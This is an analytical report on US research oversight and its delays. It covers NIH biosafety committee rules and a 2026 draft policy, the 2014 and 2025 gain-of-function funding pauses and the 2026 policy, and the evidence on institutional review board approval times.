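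In December 2013 the Institute of Medicine concluded that most gene transfer trials were no longer novel or controversial enough to need RAC review. It said that most individual reviews added nothing to the protection other bodies gave and that their paperwork might be holding back science, according to the National Academy of Sciences announcement in Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). The Institute still saw a use for national review, and suggested that NIH use the RAC as a model for rigorous review of human research in other emerging fields. On this view, national review is worth having when a technique is so new that ordinary reviewers lack experience with it.

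NIH took more than five years to remove the RAC's role completely. It proposed deleting the committee from the Guidelines in August 2018 (NIH 2018) and issued the final notice in April 2019, after 43 public comments (NIH 2019). Varmus had made a similar proposal 23 years earlier. The RAC may have survived so long partly because it gave the public its only chance to watch the review of a gene therapy trial. FDA, the IRBs and the IBCs all met in private.

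### Six ordinary experiments under the current rules

With the RAC gone, gene therapy trials are just one of the six categories in the current Guidelines. The examples below follow NIH's definitions and a University of Washington summary for researchers.

| Category | Ordinary example | Who must approve before the start |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Director | Giving a disease-causing bacterium resistance to a drug that doctors use against it | NIH Director and local committee |
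| NIH office | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and local committee |
| Human gene transfer | Treating patients with a virus that carries a replacement gene | Local committee, IRB and FDA |
| Committee approval | Injecting a mouse with a gene-carrying virus | Local committee |
| Notification | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest containment | Nobody, but the researcher notifies the committee at the start |
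| Exempt | Copying a gene in *E. coli* K-12 | Nobody |

A drug-resistance experiment may not need the NIH Director's approval or a public comment period if NIH staff rule that it is equivalent to one the Director has already approved. There must be no substantive difference between the two and no new evidence of risk. The first laboratory faces the full delay, and later ones can use its approval as a precedent. For the most potent toxins, NIH's Office of Science Policy sets the containment conditions after consulting outside experts.

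The local biosafety committee does not review human gene transfer when a doctor treats a single patient, in an emergency or otherwise, under FDA's rules for access to experimental products.

Most of the local committee's work probably comes from experiments that need only its approval. For these, the researcher files a registration document that gives the source of the DNA, the sequences, the host and carrier, any foreign protein the experiment will produce, and the containment. The committee must approve the risk assessment and the containment level before the work can start.

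An exemption takes precedence if an experiment also fits the approval or notification category. Scientists debated the safety of *E. coli* K-12 for years in the 1970s, and routine cloning in that strain is now exempt.

Small differences in method can change the level of review. A laboratory can buy a genetically modified mouse without notifying its biosafety committee, but it has to notify the committee if it makes the mouse itself, and wait for approval if it injects the mouse with a gene-carrying virus. A genetically modified zebrafish needs approval from the start, because rodents are the only animals in the notification category. One biosafety professional complained that rodents "can run away", while zebrafish can't survive outside a heated facility.

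Universities also add their own requirements. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) requires researchers to register exempt experiments with its committee. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells anyone who is unsure of an experiment's category to register it. This caution is sensible for a university that could lose NIH money over a mistake, but it means some experiments go through a local step that the national rules don't require.

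### Evidence on committee turnaround

There is little evidence on how long local biosafety committees take. ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026, and its response to NIH (ABSA International, 2026) is a good recent source on how the committees work. The response contains many complaints and proposals but no turnaround times.

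The meeting schedule accounts for part of the wait. Without delegated review, even a routine experiment in the approval category has to wait for a committee meeting, regardless of its risk. If a committee meets monthly and applications arrive evenly, the average wait for a meeting is about 15 days, not counting any time spent answering questions. If it meets quarterly, the average is about 45 days.

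The comments in ABSA International's surveys suggest other sources of delay. One respondent wrote that many committees review much more than they need to because the scope of the rules is hard to determine. Another wanted a database of research that NIH has already judged safe, so that institutions would stop asking for the same approval. A third asked NIH to tell researchers about biosafety requirements earlier in the grant process, rather than just before the agreements are signed. Another complaint concerned gene therapy products that miss their manufacturing specification. A company can sometimes still offer such a product to patients through an access programme, but the committee must approve it first unless the programme is for a single patient.

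Respondents also described large differences between institutions. One saw "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, and nine colleagues marked their agreement. Another, who had moved from military research to a university, thought compliance depended mainly on how much money and staff the institution gave it, and saw minimal oversight and a lot of box-ticking where it was a low priority.

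These comments can't show how common the problems are. The respondents were anonymous and chose to take part, and most of them run the review system rather than wait for its approval. Some wanted more oversight, such as outside sign-off before a laboratory reopens after a serious safety failure. Still, biosafety staff have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own committees' unnecessary work, except perhaps to win more resources, so their admission of over-review deserves some weight.

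A proper estimate would need each project's submission and approval dates, its category, and the number of days the committee spent waiting for the researcher. The annual updates that NIH requires from institutions cover changes to the committee, not the speed of its reviews. Meeting minutes may help, because institutions must now publish them for committee meetings held since June 1, 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). If the minutes also gave the date each application arrived, anyone could calculate the total wait at every NIH-funded institution in the country.

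Even with those dates, a researcher would need a comparison group. Experiments in the notification category might provide one, since they start without a wait and often happen in the same laboratories as experiments that need approval. The notification experiments are less risky and perhaps simpler, so the comparison would be imperfect but better than none.

### NIH's proposed replacement

NIH launched an initiative to modernize its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and published a draft policy on August 19, 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026. The policy could not apply before April 2027, because comments on the draft stay open until October 19 and the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published.

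Delegated review would shorten the wait for many experiments that now need a full committee meeting. Delegates could approve minor amendments, experiments with toxins that aren't on the federal list of the most dangerous ones, and experiments that add low-risk genes using carriers that can't replicate or insert themselves into the genome. They could send anything doubtful to the full committee.

But the draft requires approval before any of the research it covers can begin. Depending on the type of research, approval would come from NIH and the committee, from the committee alone, or from the committee's delegate. A laboratory that can now create a modified mouse and notify the committee the same day would have to wait for the delegate's approval. Routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12 could also lose its exemption, because work with genetically modified microbes in the lowest risk group would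 need the delegate's approval. The institution might avoid this by concluding that the work poses no known or potential risk to human health, since the policy covers only research that poses such a risk. ABSA International had asked for the lowest-risk work to be exempt, to need only registration, or to go to a biosafety officer or other designated reviewer.

NIH describes the draft as "removing red tape for low-risk research". Whether it saves time overall depends on how fast the delegates are and how many projects need approval for the first time. Suppose a delegate answers in 3 days and a full committee in 15. Each project that moves from the committee to a delegate saves 12 days, and each project that used to start without approval loses 3. The policy would then save time only if it added fewer than four newly reviewed projects for every one it moved from the committee. Routine cloning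 is so common that the ratio could easily be higher. If delegates answered the same day, the new requirement would cause little delay.

The draft would also extend the policy to unmodified microbes that cause human disease, though a delegate could approve work with the less dangerous ones. It would exempt most research on modified plants and some human trials. The local committee now reviews trials of any synthetic genetic material that cells can translate into protein. Under the draft, it would review a product only if it can shed, replicate or integrate into the genome, if giving it to patients involves a riskier procedure, or if it contains an unmodified disease-causing microbe. A trial of a messenger RNA vaccine would probably no longer need the committee's review.

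The draft would make it easier to settle requests to work at a lower containment level. NIH must now approve every such request. According to NIH's comparison of the draft with the current rules, local committees could decide requests involving moderately dangerous microbes. They could also decide requests involving more dangerous microbes if NIH had already approved the same kind of work. NIH would publish those decisions, which addresses the complaint about repeated requests.

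The draft would create one new national bottleneck. NIH would have to approve an institution's written assurance of how it would comply before the institution could conduct any research under the policy. Each approved assurance would last up to four years. The rule would apply to existing grants as well as new ones, so NIH would have to approve assurances for all the institutions it funds within about six months, or allow them to continue in the meantime. In 1977 NIH took almost six months to certify a single vector that the RAC had already approved. The draft sets no deadline for approving an assurance. It promises an answer to requests to lower containment "in a timely manner" but gives no number of days.

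## The gain-of-function funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

Local biosafety committees review one project at a time. US officials have twice gone further and stopped funding a whole class of pathogen experiments, the ones that worried them most. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and the disputed kind may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The first pause ran from October 2014 to December 2017. The second began in May 2025 and was still in force in early October 2026.

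### The H5N1 moratorium of 2012

In 2011 scientists disclosed that they had made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that passed easily among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Critics feared that such a virus could escape from a laboratory. In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers agreed to halt such experiments and did so for a year, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, a reprint of a 2014 *Nature* report.

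Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, thought the experiments were worth their risks. He conceded in a paper that November that a proper discussion with the critics might "delay or even immobilize" some important work. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson reads the remark as an attempt to portray the critics as enemies of public health. The remark also fairly describes what a pause does, though Fauci did not quantify the delay.

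### What the 2014 pause covered

In mid-2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled dangerous pathogens in several accidents, which restarted the argument. On October 17, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function projects. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014).

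The U.S. Government (2014) explained in answers to common questions that November that the pause applied to every influenza virus, including mild strains, but only if the experiment would produce infectious virus that could copy itself. Researchers could still work with isolated genes and computer models, and they could collect and test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the virus more dangerous. The pause did not cover Ebola, although West Africa was in the middle of an outbreak.

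The pause named three kinds of virus, so a scientist who worked on tuberculosis knew without asking anyone that it didn't apply. For scientists who did work on the three viruses, whether it applied depended on what someone could "reasonably" anticipate. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist then at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, pointed out that viruses mutate all the time. He found it hard to say how much deliberate mutation would bring an experiment under the pause.

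The test also referred to mammals in general rather than to humans specifically. Researchers sometimes adapt a human virus to make mice ill so that they can try drugs or vaccines on them. The wording could cover the adapted virus because it is more harmful to a mammal, though it may be no more dangerous to humans.

The government meant to replace the pause with a permanent policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises federal agencies, would draft recommendations, and the National Research Council would hold a conference on them. The target was six months for the recommendations and three for the policy, but the pause would continue if the work ran late.

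### How officials and researchers applied it

NIH continued to review applications that the pause might cover. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), reviewers who spotted possible gain-of-function work recorded it in an administrative note and scored the application as usual. A programme official, the NIH employee who manages a grant, then judged whether the pause applied. If it did, the official could discuss with the researcher whether to redirect the money to experiments outside the pause. An application could therefore earn an excellent score and still receive no funding. Redirection kept laboratories running, but it also hid some of the lost research, because a project that gave up its original question would not appear to have stopped.

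NIH first identified 18 projects already under way that the pause might cover. It wrote to the lead scientists, asking them to assess whether the pause applied, and then went through individual experiments and results with them. Scientists working under federal contracts had to stop covered work. The pause was voluntary for those with grants, but NIH refused to provide continuation funding for covered work, so they could carry on only until their next instalment was due.

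Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had published one of the ferret studies, ran one of the best-known laboratories in the field. In the first week of the pause, he said he would comply once he understood which of his projects it affected, and he hoped that important research would not be "delayed indefinitely". While waiting to learn which projects are covered, a cautious scientist may hold back an experiment that turns out to be allowed. The government's tallies of stopped projects would not include that lost time.

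The head of the funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. The scientist started with the programme official, whose colleagues decided whether the pause covered the experiment and whether it might qualify for an exemption. They sent cases that might qualify to the head of the agency for a written decision. The government promised to decide as quickly as possible but set no deadline.

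### The projects that stopped

The usual figures come from Francis Collins, then the NIH director. When the pause ended, he told *The New York Times* that it had affected 21 projects already under way. Ten of these, on influenza or MERS, had received exceptions over the years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017), a digest of the press coverage. The earlier count of 18 is consistent with his figure, because it was a first list of projects that might be covered, and the government warned at the time that the number could change.

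Nearly half of the affected projects received an exception meant for urgent research. Either officials interpreted "urgently necessary" broadly, or the original definition covered a good deal of work that the government wanted. The second explanation seems likely for at least some of the MERS projects, if the scientists were adapting the virus to animals to test treatments. Projects that received an exception still lost time waiting for it, and some seem to have waited a long time.

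Collins told *Science* that the other eleven projects were "probably obsolete", and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to reapply. If all eleven stopped completely for the full 38 months, they lost a combined 35 years or so of project time. This figure is probably too high for those eleven, because parts of a project could often continue. It also excludes the ten exempted projects and every new proposal that went unfunded.

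It is harder to say how much science was lost in those years. The field lost little if other researchers had meanwhile answered the same questions by safer methods, but it never got the answers if the questions had gone out of date. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, thought the loss was small either way, saying in 2017 that such experiments had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. Casadevall had objected in 2014 that there was no real evidence the experiments were so risky. They could both be right, because Lipsitch was talking about the benefit of the research and Casadevall about its danger.

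The pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. On January 9, 2017, the White House issued guidance telling departments how to set up their own review of this research. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, issued its review framework on December 19, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Researchers spent the final eleven months waiting for one department to turn general guidance into a procedure. The original plan had allowed three months for writing and publishing the whole policy.

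### Case-by-case review after 2017

The 2017 framework covered any pathogen, but its criteria were much stricter than the pause's. A "potential pandemic pathogen" had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death in them. The framework applied to research that officials could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced form of such a pathogen. A mouse-adapted virus would fall outside the framework unless it also met both criteria for humans.

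NIH peer reviewers again noted possible cases without changing the proposal's score. Programme officials then checked every proposal NIH was considering funding, and sent those covered by the framework to a department panel of experts from several fields. Applicants had to show that their laboratory was secure, that the results would be useful, and that no safer method could produce them.

This design was far less burdensome than the pause, at least for everyone outside the framework. The panel reviewed only projects that were already good enough to fund, and other laboratories could start without it. The high bar presumably kept the number of cases small. The delay for the few projects that did go to the panel is hard to establish, because NIH's notice set no time limit for the review and didn't promise to publish the number of cases or how long they took. Lipsitch welcomed a formal process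 but thought proposals to make a virus of this kind should always be refused.

In 2024 the government replaced the framework with a wider policy that combined the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens with the oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. The next pause came before there was much time to see how fast the new policy worked.

### The 2025 suspension

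An executive order of May 5, 2025, suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research while the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote a new policy. The order set a deadline of 120 days, but the work took 441. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the new policy would lead to a ban, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

On June 18 NIH told institutions it was looking for research on an infectious agent or toxin that involved "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", according to the notice as quoted in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). Unlike the 2014 pause, the notice didn't limit this to a few named viruses.

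NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so experts don't usually consider it a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

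These cases suggest that the suspension reached well beyond the research that started the argument. The ferret experiments aimed to find out how a flu virus could become more transmissible among mammals, and a study of antibodies has no obvious similarity to them.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes:

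- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses)
- interfering with a useful immune response to the agent, or with a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
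- making a population of humans, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 flu virus

Federal money cannot support research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes falls into a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund this work after an independent board reviews it and recommends that it go ahead.

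Purely computational research may continue unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research with those parties abroad and requires agencies to assess other risky projects in countries with weak oversight.

The main difference between the two categories is probability. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and falls outside the policy if they think it technically possible but highly unlikely. A project with a "substantial risk" of the outcome falls under the ban. The policy doesn't define these phrases with numbers. If experts thought an experiment had a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, someone would have to decide whether that was non-trivial, which would mean a review, or substantial, which would mean a ban.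 A legal analysis on Mondaq calls the distinction "critical" and advises institutions to prepare procedures they can defend.

Two other passages make it harder to tell which research is banned. The policy bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of research that may lead to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. It's unclear whether a large enough benefit could exempt an experiment from the ban. The policy also requires a risk mitigation plan for potential gain-of-function projects, but its definition of the plan says it is not a way to allow either dangerous or potential gain-of-function research. Read literally, that contradicts the rule that agencies may fund the second kind. The policy probably means that scientists must change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous.

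### Duties, review times and penalties

Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must now decide whether the project falls into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a review committee at the institution must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before they apply. If the agency is interested, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and the mitigation plan, which go to the independent board. That board will serve the whole government, and its members will include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement.

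The board should answer within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". A 90-day wait before a three-year project adds about 8 percent to the total time. That figure excludes the time needed to prepare the documents and answer any questions from the board, and the policy has no provision for pausing the 90-day count during those questions. Agencies can ask for an expedited review, within 30 days, when a declared emergency or national security requires it. This speeds up the review of potential gain-of-function work, but there is no general exception for urgent research that falls under the ban.

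Scientists must also keep checking after the work begins. If a project that the board hasn't reviewed turns out to have even "the potential to meet the definition of potential" gain-of-function research, the scientist should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution's committee, and tell the agency. If the work may meet the definition of banned gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The policy sets no deadline for telling the scientist that work may resume. When experiments depend on one another, an unexpected halt could delay the research longer than the initial review.

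The penalties include loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life sciences money. They can apply to scientists who fail to recognize banned research as well as those who conceal it, and an employer may share responsibility for an employee's violation. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

This gives scientists a strong reason to send doubtful projects for review. For a scientist who cares only about lost time, a 90-day review is better than risking a five-year exclusion whenever the chance of a punishable mistake is more than about one in twenty. Institutions also risk losing funding, so they may insist on review at much lower odds. If many do, the single board will receive a lot of harmless projects, and the 90-day target will be hard to meet.

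### Whether the policy is too vague or too broad

Supporters of the ban think this caution is overdue. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, argues that the banned research can significantly endanger American lives. He also thinks agencies should no longer judge the risks of projects they want to fund. That is a reasonable argument for an independent board, whether or not one supports the ban.

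Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against this research, likes the emphasis on the individual scientist, who understands the experiment better than any official does. He sees some of the delay as a benefit because he thinks the new steps will give researchers time to think, which he says they have badly lacked for twenty years. He also prefers broad categories to a list of pathogens, because no list can cover everything scientists might do.

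The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks if it shuts down whole categories of research. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society also called the difference between the banned and potential categories ambiguous.

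Wain-Hobson dismisses the complaint about breadth as nonsense, because a 2004 expert report had already listed seven similar categories of research of concern. But whether a broad list is reasonable depends on what happens to the projects it covers, since a list that is sensible for choosing which projects to review more closely can still be too broad for a ban.

Two other critics disagree about the policy's main fault. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter controls, but he complains that nobody can predict how officials will apply the policy. He says the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a *Science* article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research"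 on infectious disease. She adds that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. Wain-Hobson answers that NIH pays for infectious disease research and has no reason to want less of it, but a policy can discourage research without being intended to.

The disagreement matters in practice because guidance can make vague rules clearer. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organization RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for the banned category. These criteria would fix most of the trouble if Lipsitch is right, but if the categories themselves are too wide, more scientists would simply learn sooner that they have to stop.

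The policy mostly repeats the language of the 2025 order, under which NIH stopped about 20 tuberculosis projects, so it looks too broad in practice. But it applies only when there are also significant consequences for society, and the agencies could state in guidance that a slow-spreading, treatable disease rarely meets that condition. For tuberculosis, then, Lipsitch's diagnosis seems more accurate, and good guidance could release most of the projects. Guidance would help less with Gronvall's point about unpredictable results. In its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR promises "a single, clear standard" that is not intended to impede basic research. Whether scientists get that standard depends almost entirely on documents that the agencies have yet to write.

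### Two pauses without an end date

| | 2014 pause | 2025 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 months | 17 months by early October 2026 |
| Original timetable | Less than 12 months | 120 days for the new policy |
| Pathogens | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | No fixed list |
| Current projects affected | 21 | 40 at NIH, then at least several more |
| Urgent work | Agency head could exempt it; 10 projects received exceptions | Policy offers faster review of potential cases, with no general exception to the ban |
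| Condition for ending | Adoption of a new federal policy | Agency guidance and a working review board |

Both pauses overran their timetables for much the same reason. Each was to end when officials finished a document, and the pause continued if they were late. The officials had other work to do, while the stopped laboratories lost research time with every extra month. The voluntary halts of 1974 and 2012 were much shorter, at seven months and a year. They were easier to end because the scientists who had called them could agree to resume under new safeguards.

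If the 2014 pause had been set to expire after a year unless the White House renewed it, officials would have had to defend each extension in public. However, dangerous work could have restarted by default because a committee was slow. Letting only lower-risk projects resume would have reduced that risk, but it would have required a definition good enough to distinguish them from more dangerous ones, which neither pause had at the start.

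According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in the second pause will stay paused until the agencies have issued their guidance under the new policy and the review mechanisms exist. Counting from July 20, the board is due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120, and NIH uses the shorter period. In September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the projects as paused, and by early October the government had announced neither the board nor the guidance.

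Projects that NIH flagged as potential gain-of-function research can't restart on the day the suspension ends, because they must then enter the new process. If the guidance arrives on time, a scientist who submits a complete application that day and waits 90 days for the board would get an answer in mid-February 2027. But institutions have until January 16 to set up the committees that must help write the applications. If an institution takes all of that time, its scientists would get an answer in mid-April at the earliest, about 22 months after NIH's June 2025 notice.

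## Review boards for medical research in the United States

Hospitals have timed their institutional review boards (IRBs) much more closely than universities have timed their biosafety committees. A drug company can take its trial elsewhere if a hospital is slow to open it, so hospitals have a commercial reason to measure how long each step takes. The resulting data are fairly good on how long an IRB takes to approve a study, but much weaker on how much sooner the study would have started without IRB review.

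### From draft to approval

The research team first writes a protocol (the full plan of the study), a consent form, and answers to the board's application questions. During administrative review, or pre-review, staff in the board's office then check the application for gaps and may send it back before any board member sees it.

A study that poses more than minimal risk goes to a full board meeting. University and hospital boards often meet weekly or monthly, according to *how long does irb approval take*, a guide from WCG, a company that runs independent boards and holds meetings several times a day. A team that just misses a monthly meeting waits about four weeks for a vote.

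The board can approve the study, approve it with conditions, defer it or reject it. After a deferral, the researchers revise the application and wait for another meeting, so an unclear consent form that takes an afternoon to fix can delay the study by a month.

Even with the review board's approval, the hospital can't enrol a patient until it has signed a contract with the sponsor, finished any reviews by its other committees and received the drug.

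### How long approval takes

A systematic review of 25 empirical studies, covering 631 boards and 336 protocols, found that approval typically took between 13 and 116 days, though many protocols took much longer. Recent medians from single institutions fall within that range. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, the monthly median for full-board studies varied between 38 and 85 days from December 2023 to December 2024. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for the third quarter of 2026, based on only nine studies, which took from 1 to 109 days.

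Some of this variation comes from differences between studies, since a cancer trial needs more thought than a trial of a new bandage. But boards also differ when they review the same study. When 68 hospitals received an identical protocol, approval took between 1 and 303 days, according to Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*.

The University of California has one of the largest sets of records. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 drug and device trials that boards at five campuses received and approved in 2014. Three of the fifteen reviewing committees handled 30 percent of the trials but produced 82 percent of the unusually slow committee reviews. The median time from first review to approval was 57 days for those three committees and 28.5 days for the other twelve.

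The other strong influence was the number of extra committees. Trials may also need a check by the biosafety or radiation safety committee, or an analysis of which costs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, will cover. At two campuses, half the trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and the median time to IRB approval was 85 days. At the other three, only 15 percent needed that many, and the median was 58 days. The difference persisted among large multi-site trials of the same phase, so Caligiuri and colleagues suspect that the campuses interpreted the same policies differently. Some of the time recorded as "IRB approval" was therefore spent on other committees' work.

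Caligiuri's team didn't try to measure the quality of the reviews, so even this many records don't provide the valid estimate of the burden that Silberman and Kahn found missing in 2011. A committee that takes 57 days may be disorganized, or it may be finding problems that faster committees miss.

### How much of the start-up delay comes from the board

David Dilts, who studied operations in health care and other industries at Vanderbilt University, set out to learn what slowed the opening of cancer trials. His team mapped more than 110 steps at Vanderbilt's cancer centre and timed over 200 protocols from January 2001 to June 2005. The median trial took 171 days to open, according to Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*. The institutional review board (IRB) took a median of 47 days, less than scientific review (70) or contracts (78.5), though almost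 everyone had told Dilts that the IRB was the cause of the delay.

The board accounts for about a quarter of the time. Its median of 47 days is 27 percent of the 171 days and 24 percent of the sum of the three medians. That sum is more than 171, which suggests that some of the work overlapped. Dilts thinks researchers blame the board because they have to answer its comments themselves but don't see the lawyers negotiating the contract.

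Board review took up a smaller share of the time, 16 percent, in STAR-2, a study of improvement research at 14 sites. The sites took 45 days on average to submit the application after receiving the documents, 14 days to get approval and another 30 to start, according to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. But both studies probably understate the board's share for academics who need no commercial contract, because they have fewer other steps to wait for.

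Even a quarter may overstate the time a hospital would save by abolishing the board. Suppose the board takes *R* days, the contract takes *C* days, and both start at once. The trial can open once both are done, so removing the board saves *R* − *C* days if the board is slower and nothing otherwise. With Vanderbilt's medians, removing the board would save no time if the two ran entirely in parallel and 47 days if they ran one after the other.

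In *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021) used records from nine large heart and circulation trials, covering 2,225 sites that obtained regulatory approval. This approval consisted of the ethics board's approval and the paperwork for shipping the drug. It took a median of 132 days, while contracts, which were handled at the same time, took a median of 143. About half the sites finished the contract first and then waited a median of 30 more days for approval. The rest got approval first and then waited a median of 46 more days for the contract.

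On these figures, removing the approval step would have saved nothing at half the sites and about a month at a typical site in the other half. The average saving would have been a small part of the 132 days: 15 days, or somewhat more because some sites waited much longer than the median. After completing both steps, the sites took a median of 66 days to enrol their first patient.

But the same study also compares sites that used a central IRB, which reviews a trial for many sites, with sites that used their own local board, and that comparison points the other way. Figures from the research company Quintiles for a single month in 2007, reported in a trade publication, show a similar gap.

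| Days | Central board | Local board |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, nine heart and circulation trials (median) | 78 | 165 |
| First patient enrolled, same trials (median) | 199 | 287 |
| Regulatory process, Quintiles | 44 | 157 |
| Contracts, Quintiles | 28 | 121 |

In the heart trials, sites with a central board got approval 87 days sooner and enrolled their first patient 88 days sooner. The lead lasted until enrolment, which suggests that contracts did not limit the gain.

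The Quintiles figures suggest why it didn't. Sites with central boards also finished their contracts 93 days faster, although a central ethics board doesn't negotiate contracts. Those sites may have been quicker at all paperwork. Goyal and colleagues couldn't compare academic with non-academic sites, a comparison that might have shown whether university hospitals accounted for much of the gap.

Norman Goldfarb, a journal editor who disputes Dilts's findings, argues that a slow board also slows the contract, because a hospital that has just missed a board meeting has no reason to hurry the contract. If he is right, the simple calculation above underestimates the time saved, because contracts would speed up once nobody was waiting for the board. The central boards probably saved time, but likely less than 88 days.

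### One board for many sites

Silberman and Kahn found that the evidence of burden is strongest for studies that several local boards review separately. Repeated review may also weaken protection. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022) point out in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* that some findings suggest it makes studies less likely to meet ethical standards.

The remedy is a single IRB, one board that reviews a study for every site. The National Cancer Institute set one up for its large treatment trials in 2001. NIH has required single review for most of the multi-site research it funds since January 2018, and the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally supported multi-site research in January 2020. Each hospital signs a reliance agreement, a contract to accept the single board's decision.

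INVESTED, an NIH-funded trial that compared two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease, was an early test of the approach. Thirteen sites that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at one site that did not. A published average for academic medical centres, 103 days, is a better comparison and reduces the difference from 40 days to 22. The 40-day difference from the single site had also shrunk to 23 days by the time the first patient enrolled, as one would expect if the sites had other work to finish.

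IREx, a national platform for these arrangements, has much more data on where the time went. The single board approved the first site in a median of 33 days and each later site within 12 days of receiving its application. But in 2020, a median of 108 days passed between the first site's approval and a later site's application. The local research office took a median of 17 of those days, and the lead team took 16 to prepare the application. Serdoz's team suspects that local researchers spent most of the rest working out their own hospital's procedure for accepting an outside board. The wait has since shortened, but a hospital that reported only the 12-day review would greatly understate the delay.

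The procedure, which was meant to save time, can also confuse people about who must approve the study. Staff who run IREx have heard of researchers who began work after their own hospital recorded its local requirements, not realizing they still needed the single board's approval.

Some of the new delay comes from hospitals repeating reviews they have handed over to another board. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop with 63 outside participants from 47 institutions. Participants said that most hospitals still require an internal application, and that some check all the regulatory criteria again. Hospitals have good reason to check some things themselves, such as whether their pharmacy can handle the drug and whether state law affects the consent form. They often keep the full IRB application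 because it is their only system for collecting that information.

NIH funded a standard agreement, SMART IRB, that was meant to remove the legal negotiations, and more than 1,300 institutions have joined it. Yet Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023) found in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* that, across 85 sites in a privately funded study, the median time to approval was longest at those that used SMART IRB. They also found that sites affiliated with major research universities took 103 days longer than others. The agreement may not have caused the longer times, since sites weren't assigned one at random and large universities may be both slower and more likely to use SMART IRB.

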